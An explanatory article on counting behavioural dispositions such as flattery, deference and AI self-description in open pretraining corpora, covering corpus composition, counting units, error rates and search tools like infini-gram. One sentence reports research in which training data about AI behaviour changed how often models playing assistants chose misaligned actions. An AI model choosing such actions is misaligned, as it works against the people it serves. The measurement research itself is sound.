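# Measuring how often a behavioral disposition is expressed in a pretraining corpus

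## Why count a disposition in a corpus, and what exactly is being counted?

A language model starts its training on a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text from which it learns to predict the next token. Current corpora hold trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words produced by a program called a tokenizer. The people who wrote this text flattered one another, deferred to experts, boasted and apologized, and some of the newer text comes from chatbots that describe themselves as AI. Each of these habits is a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. The prevalence of a disposition is the share of a corpus that expresses it, measured in a stated unit such as documents or tokens.

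A computer can count every appearance of the words "Eiffel Tower" in a corpus, but it can't count flattery or deference this way because no fixed set of words expresses them. Researchers therefore count a proxy for the disposition, such as a telltale phrase, a subject where the disposition tends to appear, or passages that a classifier flags. Every proxy misses some cases and wrongly includes others.

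Researchers measure how often a disposition appears in a corpus mainly to test whether models pick up traits in proportion to exposure. There is some evidence that they learn facts and tasks this way. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which models did better on tasks that resembled their pretraining data. If dispositions work the same way, a developer could forecast a model's flattery from its data and change the data before training. If a rare trait is easy to learn, something other than its frequency must explain that, perhaps later training. The test compares a trait's frequency with how easily models learn it, so an error in measuring frequency also affects the result.

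Infini-gram, a search engine for training corpora, grew out of a similar question. Its developer recounts in *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* that he wanted to know whether a proverb's frequency in the training data was related to how strongly large models tend to finish it with the usual last word, even when instructed to use a different one. Because a proverb is an exact string, he could count it once the search engine existed. Before counting a disposition, a researcher has to decide what qualifies as an instance.

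### The corpora that outsiders can inspect

Companies publish little about what their commercial models were trained on, so outsiders study the corpora that a few groups have released in full. They treat these as stand-ins for the closed corpora, which they cannot inspect.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the Dolma corpus in 2024. It contains about 3.06 trillion tokens in 4.37 billion documents. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supply 2,479 billion of the tokens, and GitHub code supplies 411 billion. The rest comprises 89 billion tokens of Reddit posts, 70 billion of scientific papers, 6 billion of public-domain books and about 4 billion of Wikipedia and Wikibooks. These counts depend on the tokenizer. The Llama tokenizer produces 411 billion tokens from the 210 million code files. *OLMo* (2024), the report on the model family that Ai2 trained on Dolma,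 gives 342 billion for the same files because it uses a different tokenizer.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a second large release from the same year. Its pool, usually known as DCLM, contains all of Common Crawl from before 2023, or 240 trillion tokens in 200 billion documents. Li, Fang and colleagues cut a training set of 3.8 trillion tokens, DCLM-Baseline, from that pool by using a classifier to score each document for its resemblance to a set of good examples and keeping the top 10%. The good examples were instruction-and-answer data and high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. DCLM-Baseline therefore favors text that reads like a patient explainer answering a question, so any measurement of helpfulness or deference in it partly reflects how the corpus was filtered.

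*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Dolma's current successor, Dolma 3, as a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens and a training mix of 5.93 trillion selected from it. Two differences from the older corpora matter when counting dispositions. Reddit is no longer a separate source in the pretraining mix, so conversation between strangers is present only where Common Crawl picked it up. The web pages run to the end of December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, while DCLM's stop within weeks of it. For that reason alone, a search for chatbots talking about themselves should find far more in Dolma 3.

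Even when a corpus is openly released, it can be too large for anyone to know everything it contains. Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that inspecting all of Dolma manually is infeasible and that they cannot completely describe its content, and Dolma 3 is larger.

### Expression, description and mention

A passage expresses a disposition, such as flattery, when a writer or speaker in it displays that disposition, as in "Your Grace has never written a dull line." A passage describes the disposition when the writer reports that somebody has it, as in "The bishop's secretary flattered him without pause." Other passages only mention the topic, as a dictionary entry on flattery does, without displaying the disposition or attributing it to anyone.

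A simple search for the word "flattery" tends to find text about flattery rather than text that flatters, because critics and lexicographers use the word and people who flatter rarely do. The difference also affects what a model learns. A model gets practice at producing flattery when it predicts a flattering secretary's own lines, but predicting a biographer's complaint about the secretary gives it practice at complaining.

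Descriptions may still have an effect, so a careful count lists them separately. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding documents about AI behavior to the training data, including research papers and news articles, changed how often models playing an AI assistant chose misaligned actions.

The definitions are harder to apply to real text than they look. Suppose a novel has a fawning courtier. The novelist isn't flattering anyone, but the courtier is a speaker who acts out the disposition, so his speeches count as expression. If the narrator adds that he was a toady, that sentence is description, and the book contains both. An analyst who cares only about how real people behave would exclude fiction, but one asking what a model has learned to predict should include it, because the model trains on the courtier's lines just as it does on other text.

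A topic search for flattery will rank an essay against flattery near the top, even though the essayist's own words only describe or mention it. Quotations in the essay are harder to classify, because a quoted compliment may be word for word what a flatterer once said to a king. One workable rule is to count a quotation as expression if the text presents it as something a person or character said to someone, and to exclude examples the essayist made up to illustrate a point. Other rules are defensible, but the analyst should write the rule down before labeling, because two labelers without one will disagree on such passages.

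Sincere praise for good work is harder to classify, and a rule about quotation marks doesn't help. Whether "The second lemma is lovely" is flattery depends on whether the lemma is dull. Flattery is praise that aims to please and that the speaker would give whatever the quality of the work, so some of the evidence for it lies outside the sentence, either in the work itself or in what the same speaker says about worse work. A disposition is a tendency across many situations, so one passage can be an instance of it but seldom proves it. Labelers therefore need a third answer, "cannot tell". Without it, they have to label unclear cases as flattery or not, and the count hides how many were unclear.

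Routine courtesy can also be mistaken for deference. A business letter may close with "I remain your obedient servant" even if its writer has no intention of deferring to the recipient. Because everyone is expected to use such phrases, they carry almost no information about who tends to defer, and counting them would exaggerate how common deference is in any archive of correspondence. The usual remedy is to count only cases where the speaker gives something up or adjusts something, such as dropping an objection because the other party outranks him. This definition excludes polite formulas, along with a few cases of sincere politeness.

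Expression and description are easy to confuse when the disposition is an AI's habit of describing itself. A passage expresses this disposition if its speaker is an AI that talks about itself as one, whereas a journalist's report that chatbots do this is a description. A science-fiction robot's line "I am a machine and I do not sleep" is therefore an expression, although a human wrote it. A chatbot reply pasted into a forum has no human author, but it is also an expression, even if the person who pasted it did so to make fun of it. An analyst estimating how much machine-written text has leaked into a corpus needs to count only the pasted reply, while one asking how often a first-person AI voice appears in the corpus needs to count both. Because a single tag cannot serve both purposes, it helps to record the speaker and the author separately.

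### The unit and the denominator

A prevalence is a fraction whose numerator and denominator both depend on choices about what to count. The people who build a corpus have usually made some of those choices already. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues had to decide what counted as a Reddit "document". They could treat each submission and comment as its own document, join a thread's comments into a dialogue and keep submissions separate, or merge each submission with all its replies. They trained small models on each version and chose single posts because those models scored better on benchmarks. That choice, made for reasons unrelated to dispositions, determines what any per-document figure for Dolma's Reddit data means.

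Documents also differ greatly in length. Dolma's totals imply an average of about 240 tokens per Reddit document and about 107,000 per book. Reddit accounts for 8.6% of the documents and 2.9% of the tokens. Books account for roughly one document in 78,000 but one token in 500.

A longer document has more chances to contain at least one instance of a disposition. Suppose that 1% of paragraphs are flattering, independently of one another. A one-paragraph document then has a 1% chance of containing flattery, and a document of *n* paragraphs has a chance of 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 87% for 200 paragraphs. If novels had 200 paragraphs and forum posts had one, an analyst who counted documents would conclude that novelists flatter 87 times as much as forum users, even though the rate per paragraph is the same.

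The same text can give very different measurements depending on the choices made. One invented example is a forum thread with five posts, ten paragraphs and 500 tokens, where the disposition being measured is flattery.

- Ana posts the opening of her short story and asks for comments (four paragraphs, 240 tokens).
- Ben replies that it is the finest opening he has read in years and that she is a born novelist (one paragraph, 20 tokens). He says this to everyone.
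- Carla lists the story's faults and praises one line of dialogue that does work (two paragraphs, 140 tokens).
- Dev remarks that Ben flatters everybody who posts here (one paragraph, 10 tokens).
- Eli pastes a chatbot's reply: a gushing paragraph of 30 tokens, then a paragraph of writing tips of 60 tokens.

Ben's post and the chatbot's first paragraph are expressions of the disposition. Carla's praise is not, because it is sincere, and neither is Dev's remark, because it is a description. The last thing needed is the occasion, a point in a text where a speaker could have expressed the disposition, whether or not they did. Here the occasions are the three replies to Ana about her story, from Ben, Carla and the chatbot.

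| What the analyst counts | Flattering | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thread as one document | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Occasions | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Speaker turns (here, posts) | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| Passages (here, paragraphs) | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Tokens | 50 | 500 | 10% |

All five figures are correct. A search for the word "flatter" would meanwhile find one post in five, Dev's, which is the wrong one.

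The figure for occasions differs in kind from the others, because its denominator leaves out text in which flattery was never on the table. The two kinds are related by a simple product. Counting in posts, and so long as flattery happens only on occasions,

prevalence among all posts = share of posts that are occasions × share of occasions taken,

which for the thread is 3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5. The first factor is about subject matter and genre, the second about how people behave when the chance arises. A corpus maker who adds a trillion tokens of code drives the overall prevalence of flattery down without altering one reply to one aspiring novelist. The share of occasions taken does not move.

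Whether a model's learning depends on the overall prevalence of a disposition or on its rate per occasion is an open question. Overall prevalence multiplied by the size of the corpus gives the amount of practice the model gets. The rate per occasion is closer to what a model needs to predict the next token in a reply to Ana. Comparing two traits by overall prevalence can also mislead, because a trait with few occasions, such as deference to a judge in court, may look rare even though nearly everyone shows it when the occasion arises. But the rate per occasion is harder to measure, because it also requires finding the occasions when the disposition was not expressed. A text search can find Ben's compliment, but a person or program has to read Carla's post to notice that she could have flattered and did not.

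Splitting threads into posts makes this even harder. Ben's sentence becomes a document without the story he is praising, so no reader could tell whether Ana deserved the praise.

Dolma's length filters would also remove most of the thread's posts. Soldaini and colleagues dropped Reddit comments under 500 characters and submissions under 400, along with comments with fewer than three votes. At roughly four characters per token, about the average for Dolma's Reddit text, Ben's post has 80 characters, Dev's 40 and the pasted reply 360. Only Ana's story and Carla's criticism are long enough to be kept, so the prevalence of flattery among posts falls from 40% to zero. Most forum flattery presumably consists of short compliments, so a count on this part of Dolma is a poor measure of how forum users treat each other, although it may accurately measure what the corpus contains.

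### The published corpus and the text a model trained on

Between the raw crawl and the finished model, developers not only remove short posts but also delete duplicates, change the proportions of the sources, repeat some documents and add new stages of training. Each step can change a disposition's prevalence.

Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents and cut them to 38.8 billion by filtering for spam, length, language and the like. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. Finally, they deleted repeated strings of 500 bytes or more from the remaining documents, keeping at least one occurrence of each, which removed another 14% of the text. Deduplication like this can greatly change the count for some dispositions. A fawning press release that ran on 300 websites shrinks to one or a few copies. A stock sentence such as a chatbot's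 standard disclaimer is well under 500 bytes, so it can survive on every page where the surrounding text differs. Other corpora were deduplicated less. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a 24-trillion-token version of DCLM still contains many near-duplicates because it was not deduplicated across the whole set. Repeated copies of a press release are unwanted in a study of how people write, but a study of what a model learned from should count the copies that remained in its training data.

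After deduplication, the Dolma 3 developers weighted the data. They trained many small models on different blends, used the results to predict which blend would lead to the best benchmark scores, and sampled the pool to match it. The table shows the resulting blend, with shares of the pool and ratios calculated from the token counts in the Olmo 3 report.

| Source in Dolma 3 | Share of pool | Share of training mix | Tokens in mix per token in pool |
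|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.37% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers with LaTeX | 0.23% | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.68 |

If *pᵢ* is the prevalence of a disposition in source *i* and *wᵢ* is that source's share of the training tokens, the prevalence in training is the sum of *wᵢpᵢ* over all sources. Suppose flattery took up 1% of the web tokens and none of the tokens from other sources. Its prevalence would be 0.87% in the pool and 0.76% in the mix. Selection within the web pages causes larger changes. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the pages into 24 topics, ranked the documents in each topic by a quality score, and repeated the best ones up to seven times. In their example, they discard the bottom 40% of a topic and use the top 5% seven times.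 A disposition found only in the discarded documents would disappear from training, while one found only in the top 5% would gain sevenfold in raw tokens.

The quality score also depends on how a page is written. The classifier's training examples of good text included two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat, so pages that read like a helpful assistant's answer probably rank high and recur more often. This can affect a count of assistant-like traits even if nobody intended it.

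Two models can also train on different amounts of the same mix. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained once on all 5.93 trillion tokens, but the developers stopped the 32-billion-parameter model at 5.5 trillion. The mix they published is a reconstruction, and its document count includes any document with at least one token used in training, so tokens are the safer unit there. Smaller experiments repeat data too. After filtering out text about AI, Tice and colleagues had 453.5 billion unique tokens left and resampled them to fill a run of 500 billion.

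Ettinger and colleagues deliberately kept chat and question-and-answer data out of the first stage of training and put them into a second stage of 100 billion tokens, called midtraining. About 6% of that stage is instruction data, and another 8% is step-by-step reasoning written by models. Much of the text in an assistant's voice that the developers chose to include is therefore outside the pretraining corpus in the strict sense. A count on the first-stage mix leaves out midtraining, which is under 2% of the total but comes near the end of base training.

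Reddit data appears again in midtraining, but in a heavily altered form. The developers used GPT-4o mini to rewrite posts and replies from academic forums on Reddit as multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9% of the stage. This rewriting keeps the subject of a thread but would almost certainly remove Ben's compliment. Speaker turns are also harder to recover, because in one of the instruction sets the developers separated messages with blank lines instead of the usual speaker markers.

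Li and colleagues trained their final model on a 4.1-trillion-token mixture of DCLM-Baseline, code and mathematics. They trained for 2.5 trillion tokens and finished on a blend with a stricter quality threshold and 30% mathematics. A prevalence for "DCLM" could therefore refer to the pool, the filtered set or the text used to train that model, and it may differ among them.

### Precision, recall and the false-positive rate

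Once the unit and the text are settled, some instrument has to flag the units that express the disposition. It will miss some of them and flag some units that don't express it, and researchers describe these errors with three ratios. Precision is the share of flagged units that express the disposition. Recall is the share of units expressing the disposition that the instrument flags. The false-positive rate is the share of units not expressing it that the instrument flags anyway.

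Imagine 10,000 forum posts, of which 200 are flattering, and a classifier with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Not flattering | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 6.4% of posts as flattering when the true prevalence is 2%, even though its recall is 75% (150/200) and its false-positive rate is only 5% (490/9,800). Honest posts outnumber flattering ones by 49 to 1, so even a low false-positive rate produces more false flags (490) than correct ones (150). Precision is therefore about 23% (150/640), which means about three in four flags are wrong. If its false-positive rate held, the same classifier would still flag about 5% of posts in a corpus with no flattery.

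The reported prevalence exceeds the true prevalence by the number of false alarms minus the number of misses, divided by the total number of posts. Here that is (490 − 50)/10,000, or 4.4 percentage points. If false alarms and misses are equal in number, the reported prevalence is correct even if the instrument flagged many of the wrong posts, so agreement with a known prevalence is weak evidence that an instrument works.

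Precision also depends on how common flattery is in the text. If this classifier were applied to a forum where half the posts are flattering, and its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, its precision would rise to about 94%. Recall and the false-positive rate vary less between sources, but they still depend on which hard cases a source contains. For example, old business letters often close with "your obedient servant", so a classifier that mistakes courtesy for flattery will have a higher false-positive rate on them than on a programming forum.

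## How far does searching for words and phrases get?

The simplest proxy for a disposition is a marker phrase, an exact string that often accompanies it. "As an AI language model" marks AI self-description fairly well, and "what a great question" might work for flattery. A computer can count every occurrence of the string in a corpus, so the count has no sampling error, and repeating the query on the same index gives the same number. The weakness of this method is in inferring the disposition from the string.

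### Counting an exact string

Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long. The search engine infini-gram avoids this with a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the corpus. Take a corpus that consists of one line, "you are right and you are kind", and treat each word as a token. A suffix is the text from some position to the end, so seven words give seven suffixes. In alphabetical order they are:

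| Place in the list | Suffix | Position where it starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | and you are kind | 3 |
| 1 | are kind | 5 |
| 2 | are right and you are kind | 1 |
| 3 | kind | 6 |
| 4 | right and you are kind | 2 |
| 5 | you are kind | 4 |
| 6 | you are right and you are kind | 0 |

The suffix array is the last column: 3, 5, 1, 6, 2, 4, 0. Each occurrence of "you are" in the corpus begins a suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes side by side, here at places 5 and 6. To count the phrase, the program only has to find where this block begins and ends, which it does by binary search. It looks at the middle of the list, place 3, and finds "kind". That comes before "you", so it discards places 0 to 3. It then looks at the middle of the rest, place 5, and finds a match. Place 4 holds "right", so the block begins at 5. A second search shows that the block runs to the end of the list. The next place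 would be 7, so the count is 7 − 5 = 2.

Each step halves the list, so a search through 2.6 trillion tokens takes about 41 steps. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) report that a count on RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes under 20 milliseconds on average. Counting a phrase of 1,000 tokens took no longer than counting one of five. They split large corpora into parts, count in each part and add up the results. The block also contains the position of every match, so a researcher can read the matches in their documents. In one of their examples, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" occurs 42 times, and the next token is always "Approach", because the phrase begins a textbook's title.

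The index takes up 7 bytes per token, three and a half times the size of the tokenized text. A later version, infini-gram mini, uses an FM-index, which stores a compressed rearrangement of the text and only some entries of the suffix array. The program computes the missing entries when it needs them. This index is 44% of the size of the corpus. Liu (2025) reports in *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* that it takes up one-twelfth of the space of the original. He and his colleagues used it to index 83 terabytes of text, including the Common Crawl snapshots of January to July 2025. Those snapshots are a good place to look for chatbot text, since they begin more than two years after the release of ChatGPT. But they are raw crawls, so a count in them may differ from one in a finished training corpus.

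The public API for infini-gram covers Dolma 1.7, DCLM-Baseline, the Pile (an older open corpus) and several others, but not Dolma 3. In the documentation's sample query, "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, or about 1,700 times per billion tokens. The rate is based on total occurrences, so a page that repeats the phrase twenty times adds twenty to the count. It also depends on the tokenizer, which for most of these indexes is Llama-2's.

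Infini-gram also matches only whole tokens. "As" and "as" are different tokens, and the Llama-2 tokenizer also distinguishes "As" after a space from "As" at the start of a line. Chatbots often open a reply with their disclaimer, so an analyst who searches for only one form could miss many disclaimers. Dropping the first word and searching for "an AI language model" avoids this problem but also returns more descriptions such as "GPT-4 is an AI language model".

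An analyst can combine phrases with AND and OR. The query "born novelist OR gifted writer AND your story OR your opening" finds places where either compliment occurs near either mention of the reader's work, because OR binds more tightly than AND. "Near" means within 100 tokens by default and 1,000 at most. If one side of an AND has more than 50,000 matches, the engine examines a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it and estimates the count from those. According to the documentation, this can return zero for combinations that do occur, such as "birds AND oil". Suppose 10 million documents contain a common phrase and 100 of them also contain the rare phrase in the query. A sample of 50,000 would include an average of 0.5 of those 100 documents, and about 60% of the time it would include none. The output has a field that marks such counts as approximate, and a zero in one of them is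 very weak evidence that the combination is absent. An analyst can raise the limit to 500,000 documents.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of index but starts from a model's reply and finds the longest stretches of it that occur word for word in the model's training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, that data is 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages of training. The tool then keeps the stretches whose words are jointly the least probable, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply, and shows up to ten source passages for each. Someone could use it to look for where a chatbot picked up an odd compliment. It cannot measure how common compliments are, because it stops at ten passages and tends to discard short, common strings, which make up most stock praise. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating the retrieved documents as the cause of what the model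 wrote.

### What a marker phrase can establish

An exact count can show that a phrase is in the corpus. Reading a sample of the hits can also give an estimate of the minimum number of times the disposition is expressed. If a phrase has 4,000 hits, and 150 out of a random 200 are real expressions of the disposition, then the corpus contains roughly 3,000 expressions with that wording, plus an unknown number with other wordings.

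Marker phrases are most useful for comparing sources that differ enormously. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) investigated where chatbots get their statements about themselves, particularly the formula they use to deny being conscious. She counted such strings in the pretraining corpora of two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, and in two collections of post-training data. The formula was almost absent from the pretraining text but frequent in the example conversations that developers use to turn a base model into an assistant. Pythia's corpus, the Pile, is also a useful baseline because its makers collected it before chatbot transcripts were common, so hits there are unlikely to be pasted replies from a modern assistant.

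A phrase can be denser in the example conversations than in the pretraining corpus but have more copies in the corpus. Šekrst gives typical sizes of about 0.6 billion tokens for the conversations and 4 trillion for pretraining. If both held the same number of copies of a phrase, it would be about 6,700 times as dense in the conversations. A phrase that occurs only once per billion pretraining tokens would still appear 4,000 times in pretraining. The counts convincingly show where a particular formula occurs, but they are less informative about AI self-description in general, since the science-fiction robot's "I am a machine and I do not sleep" contains no chatbot formula.

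Flattery has no marker as good as this one. "Great question" can be flattery, but lecturers also say it to gain time, hosts of question-and-answer sessions say it to be polite, and some people say it because they think the question is great. Longer, more effusive phrases would probably have higher precision, but each is rare.

### Missed expressions and false hits

Searching for a list of phrases has low recall, because people can flatter in an unlimited number of ways and skilled flatterers avoid stock phrases, which sound insincere. Ben, the forum user who tells everyone that they are born novelists, called Ana's opening the finest he had read in years. A search for "great story" or "you are so talented" would miss his post. The flattery that a search does find tends to be crude and formulaic. Recall also differs between sources. If a phrase list catches 10% of the flattery on a forum and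 1% of the flattery in old letters, the forum will seem ten times as flattering as the letters even if flattery is equally common in both.

The hits also need checking, because a passage can contain a phrase without expressing the disposition. A guide for teachers may mention "as an AI language model" only as a sign of a machine-written essay. A person who writes "As an AI language model, I cannot attend your wedding" is joking. "Nice work, genius" under a video of a collapsing shed is sarcasm, not flattery. For quotations, the analyst needs to apply the rule written down beforehand, because a search doesn't distinguish a compliment given to a king from an essayist's made-up example.

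Boilerplate is the most common way for one writer's single decision to produce thousands of hits. A shop that puts "Thank you for your excellent taste" at the foot of every page adds one hit per page. Template text is common in these corpora. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which presents tools for counting and searching large corpora, reports that unusual peaks in document length often come from near-identical text generated from a template, and that the most frequent ten-token sequence in the Pile is a dash repeated ten times. Counting each website once, or at least reporting how many sites the hits come from, limits the distortion.

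One way to raise low recall is to read the hits, add other telling phrases from them to the list, and search again. Someone who starts with "as an AI language model" soon finds "I don't have personal opinions" and "my training data". But each new phrase comes from a document that already contained a listed one, so the list only reaches phrases linked to the starting ones through shared documents. Imagine 1,000 flattering posts, of which 300 use stock phrases that often occur together and 700 are tailored compliments like Ben's. The list can grow until it catches all 300. Reading more hits then yields no new phrases, so the list looks complete even though its recall is 30%. Only a sample of the unflagged text would reveal the other 700. Longer lists usually lower precision too, since civil servants and judges also write that they have no personal opinions on a matter.

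### Grammatical patterns

Researchers can count expressions with varied wording quite well if their grammar is fixed. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied why English speakers accept "she gave the library the books" but not "she donated the library the books". According to one theory, statistical preemption, speakers learn to avoid the odd form because they keep hearing "donated the books to the library" where the odd form could have appeared. To test this on language models, Guo, Wu and Yiu needed to know how often each of 120 verbs occurs in its usual construction and in the competing one.

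They collected sentences with each verb from Dolma and the Pile and ran a parser, a program that labels the grammatical role of each word. In "She donated the books to the library", the parser marks "books" as the direct object and "library" as the object of "to", and a template recognizes that arrangement whatever the nouns are. From the two counts they calculated a score for each verb:

score = (usual uses + 1) / (usual uses + competing uses + 2)

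A verb with 78 usual and 20 competing uses scores 79/100, or 0.79. The scores from Dolma and the Pile correlated at r = 0.94, so the verbs' preferences were nearly the same in both corpora. The correlation is weaker evidence that the method is accurate, because the same parser and templates produced both sets of scores and would have made the same mistakes in each.

The hand checks are better evidence of accuracy. Two graduate students who did not know the hypothesis labelled 500 sentences for each of three types of construction, and the program's precision was between 92% and 96%. Guo and colleagues had less evidence about recall. They inspected 200 sentences that the program had rejected and found that 87% were rightly rejected. Most of the wrong rejections came from parser errors on long or coordinated sentences. The recall this implies depends on how many sentences the program rejects.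 If its precision is 95% and it accepts 60 of every 100 sentences, wrongly rejecting 13% of the other 40, it finds 57 real cases and misses about 5, for a recall of 92%. If it accepts only 10 of every 100, it finds 9.5 and misses about 12, and recall falls to 45%.

The verb scores resemble a rate per occasion, because anyone who writes about donating books to a library has to pick one of the two constructions, and the parser can recognize both. Flattery has no such pair of constructions. A pattern like "the finest [noun] I have read" would match Ben's post and many variants that an exact phrase would miss, but it would also match sincere praise. "The second lemma is lovely" has the same grammar whether the lemma is lovely or dull. And a reader who declines to flatter may criticize, change the subject or praise something that deserves it, so no template can find the occasions when someone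 could have flattered but didn't.

### Approximate and ranked search

Another way to loosen an exact search is to accept words with similar meanings. *SoftMatcha* (2025) introduced a tool that does this for corpora of billions of words, and Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, extended the approach to 1.4 trillion tokens, with 95% of searches finishing within 0.28 seconds. Their program represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts. It compares a query with a candidate phrase word by word and combines the similarities *cᵢ* into one score:

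similarity = 1 − log_β(Σ(β^(1−cᵢ) − 1) + 1), with β = 10,000

The formula gives two phrases a score close to the similarity of their worst-matching pair of words. "Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63 and "medal" and "medals" 0.85, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62. The program also allows for added or missing words, with only a small penalty for words like "the" that carry little information. To limit the number of candidates, it builds phrases one word at a time and drops any partial phrase that never occurs in the corpus.

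Given the query "the finest opening I have read", this kind of search could find "the best beginning I've read", which an exact search would miss. It would still miss "you are a born novelist", which shares neither words nor near-synonyms with the query. It can also match words that are alternatives rather than synonyms, such as gold and bronze in the medal example. "Best" and "worst" also occur in similar contexts, so a loose search for praise may return insults.

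Yoneda and colleagues class their method as exhaustive, meaning that it finds every phrase above the chosen similarity threshold. The program can also lower the threshold automatically until it finds the number of phrases the user requested. This is convenient for browsing, but an analyst who wants a count has to fix the threshold and report it. Overlapping matches, such as "born novelist" inside "a born novelist", should count once.

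Ranked retrieval depends less on exact wording. Keyword ranking methods such as BM25 ignore word order and score documents by how many of the query's words they contain, giving rare words more weight. Dense search turns passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors are nearest to the query's. It can find a compliment that shares no words with the query, but Yoneda and colleagues say it captures coarse topic similarity. A carpenter's flattering remark about a customer's table is likely to end up near other passages about tables.

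Neither kind of ranking produces a total. A user who asks for the 100 best matches gets 100, even from a corpus without any flattery. Reading them shows how many are really flattery, but not how many more examples are further down the ranking, among billions of passages. An analyst could count every passage above a minimum score, but that would be using the ranking as a classifier, and its precision and recall at that score would need to be measured. Ranked search is more useful before counting begins, for collecting varied examples of flattery that a phrase list might not suggest.

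## What does a topic or keyword proxy measure?

A phrase search misses flattery expressed in unexpected words. A topic proxy avoids this problem by measuring the amount of text where flattery ought to be common, such as forum comments, rather than looking for flattery itself. The analyst can identify this text by its source, by a topic or format label on each page, or by a list of keywords, and then uses the amount found as a stand-in for the amount of flattery.

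The two amounts are related by the same weighted sum as for the sources of a corpus, here with only two parts:

prevalence = topic share × rate inside the topic + remaining share × rate outside it

Suppose forum comments make up 10% of a corpus's tokens, and flattery takes up 3% of the tokens in the comments and 0.2% elsewhere. The prevalence of flattery in the whole corpus is then 0.10 × 3% + 0.90 × 0.2%, or 0.48%. The comments' 10% share is about twenty times too high as an estimate of that prevalence, and more than a third of the flattery is outside the comments.

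Analysts more often use topic shares to compare corpora, assuming that more comments mean more flattery. This works only if the flattery rates inside and outside comments are the same in both corpora. In a second corpus, comments might make up 15% of the tokens but come from strictly moderated forums, where the flattery rate is 1%. If the rate outside comments is still 0.2%, the overall prevalence is 0.32%, a third lower than in the first corpus, even though the topic share is 50% higher.

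To find out how often text inside and outside the topic expresses the disposition, someone has to read samples of both and judge each passage, which the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Counting by source

Reddit, a possible proxy for informal conversation, supplies 2.9% of Dolma's tokens. This share can roughly indicate how much flattery the corpus contains only if the rate of flattery on Reddit is known and steady. That rate presumably differs a lot between a forum for criticizing first drafts and a singer's fan club. A rate measured on Reddit itself would probably also be too high for Dolma's filtered posts.

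A source share also leaves out similar conversation from other places. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) point out that early corpora combined named sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, while most training text now comes from general web crawls with no summary of their contents. They found that comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of a cleaned sample of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl. If the same were true of Dolma's web pages, they would contain about 206 billion tokens of such text, more than twice the 89 billion in the Reddit portion.

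### Topic and format labels

Wettig and colleagues obtained the 8.3% figure with WebOrganizer, a pair of classifiers that assign each web page one of 24 topics, such as Health or Literature, and one of 24 formats, such as News Article or Comment Section. They wrote definitions of the categories and prompted Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, to label sample pages. They then trained two much smaller models to predict its labels, because running the large model on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute.

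Format is probably a better guide than topic to a disposition like flattery, which depends on who is talking to whom. In a comment section, for example, readers reply to a writer whatever the subject. Topic and format labels overlap very little, with a normalized mutual information of about 0.10. This measure is 0 when the labels are independent and 1 when each determines the other. When Wettig and colleagues automatically grouped pages by similarity of content, the groups didn't recover the formats. They scored about 0.46 against the topic labels but only 0.13 against the format labels.

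An analyst can also combine the topic and format labels. If the two were independent, comment sections about literature would make up 8.3% × 4.9%, or about 0.4%, of the tokens. Ana's thread about her short story would probably belong there. The rate of flattery should vary less within this group than across all comment sections, but the analyst still has to measure that rate.

The labels contain errors too. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident of the format, the small classifier agreed with it 91.8% of the time, and 80.5% of the time for the format with the lowest agreement. These figures exclude the 21% of pages where the large model was less confident, and they measure agreement with a model rather than with people. Each page is also labeled only with its most prominent format, so fifty compliments in the comments below a long news story add nothing to the total for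 comment sections.

Quality filters can change the shares considerably. Wettig and colleagues calculated what two common filters would select from their corpus. One is FineWeb-Edu, which scores pages for educational value, and the other is the DCLM filter, the classifier used to build DCLM-Baseline.

| Format | Share before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After the DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
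| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Audio transcript | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

With the earlier invented rates (3% in comment sections and 0.2% elsewhere), the prevalence of flattery would be 0.43% without filtering, 0.32% after FineWeb-Edu and 0.55% after the DCLM filter. But the filters don't keep a random sample of comment pages. The DCLM filter may well score threads with patient explanations higher than threads full of one-line compliments, so flattery could become rarer even as comment sections become more common.

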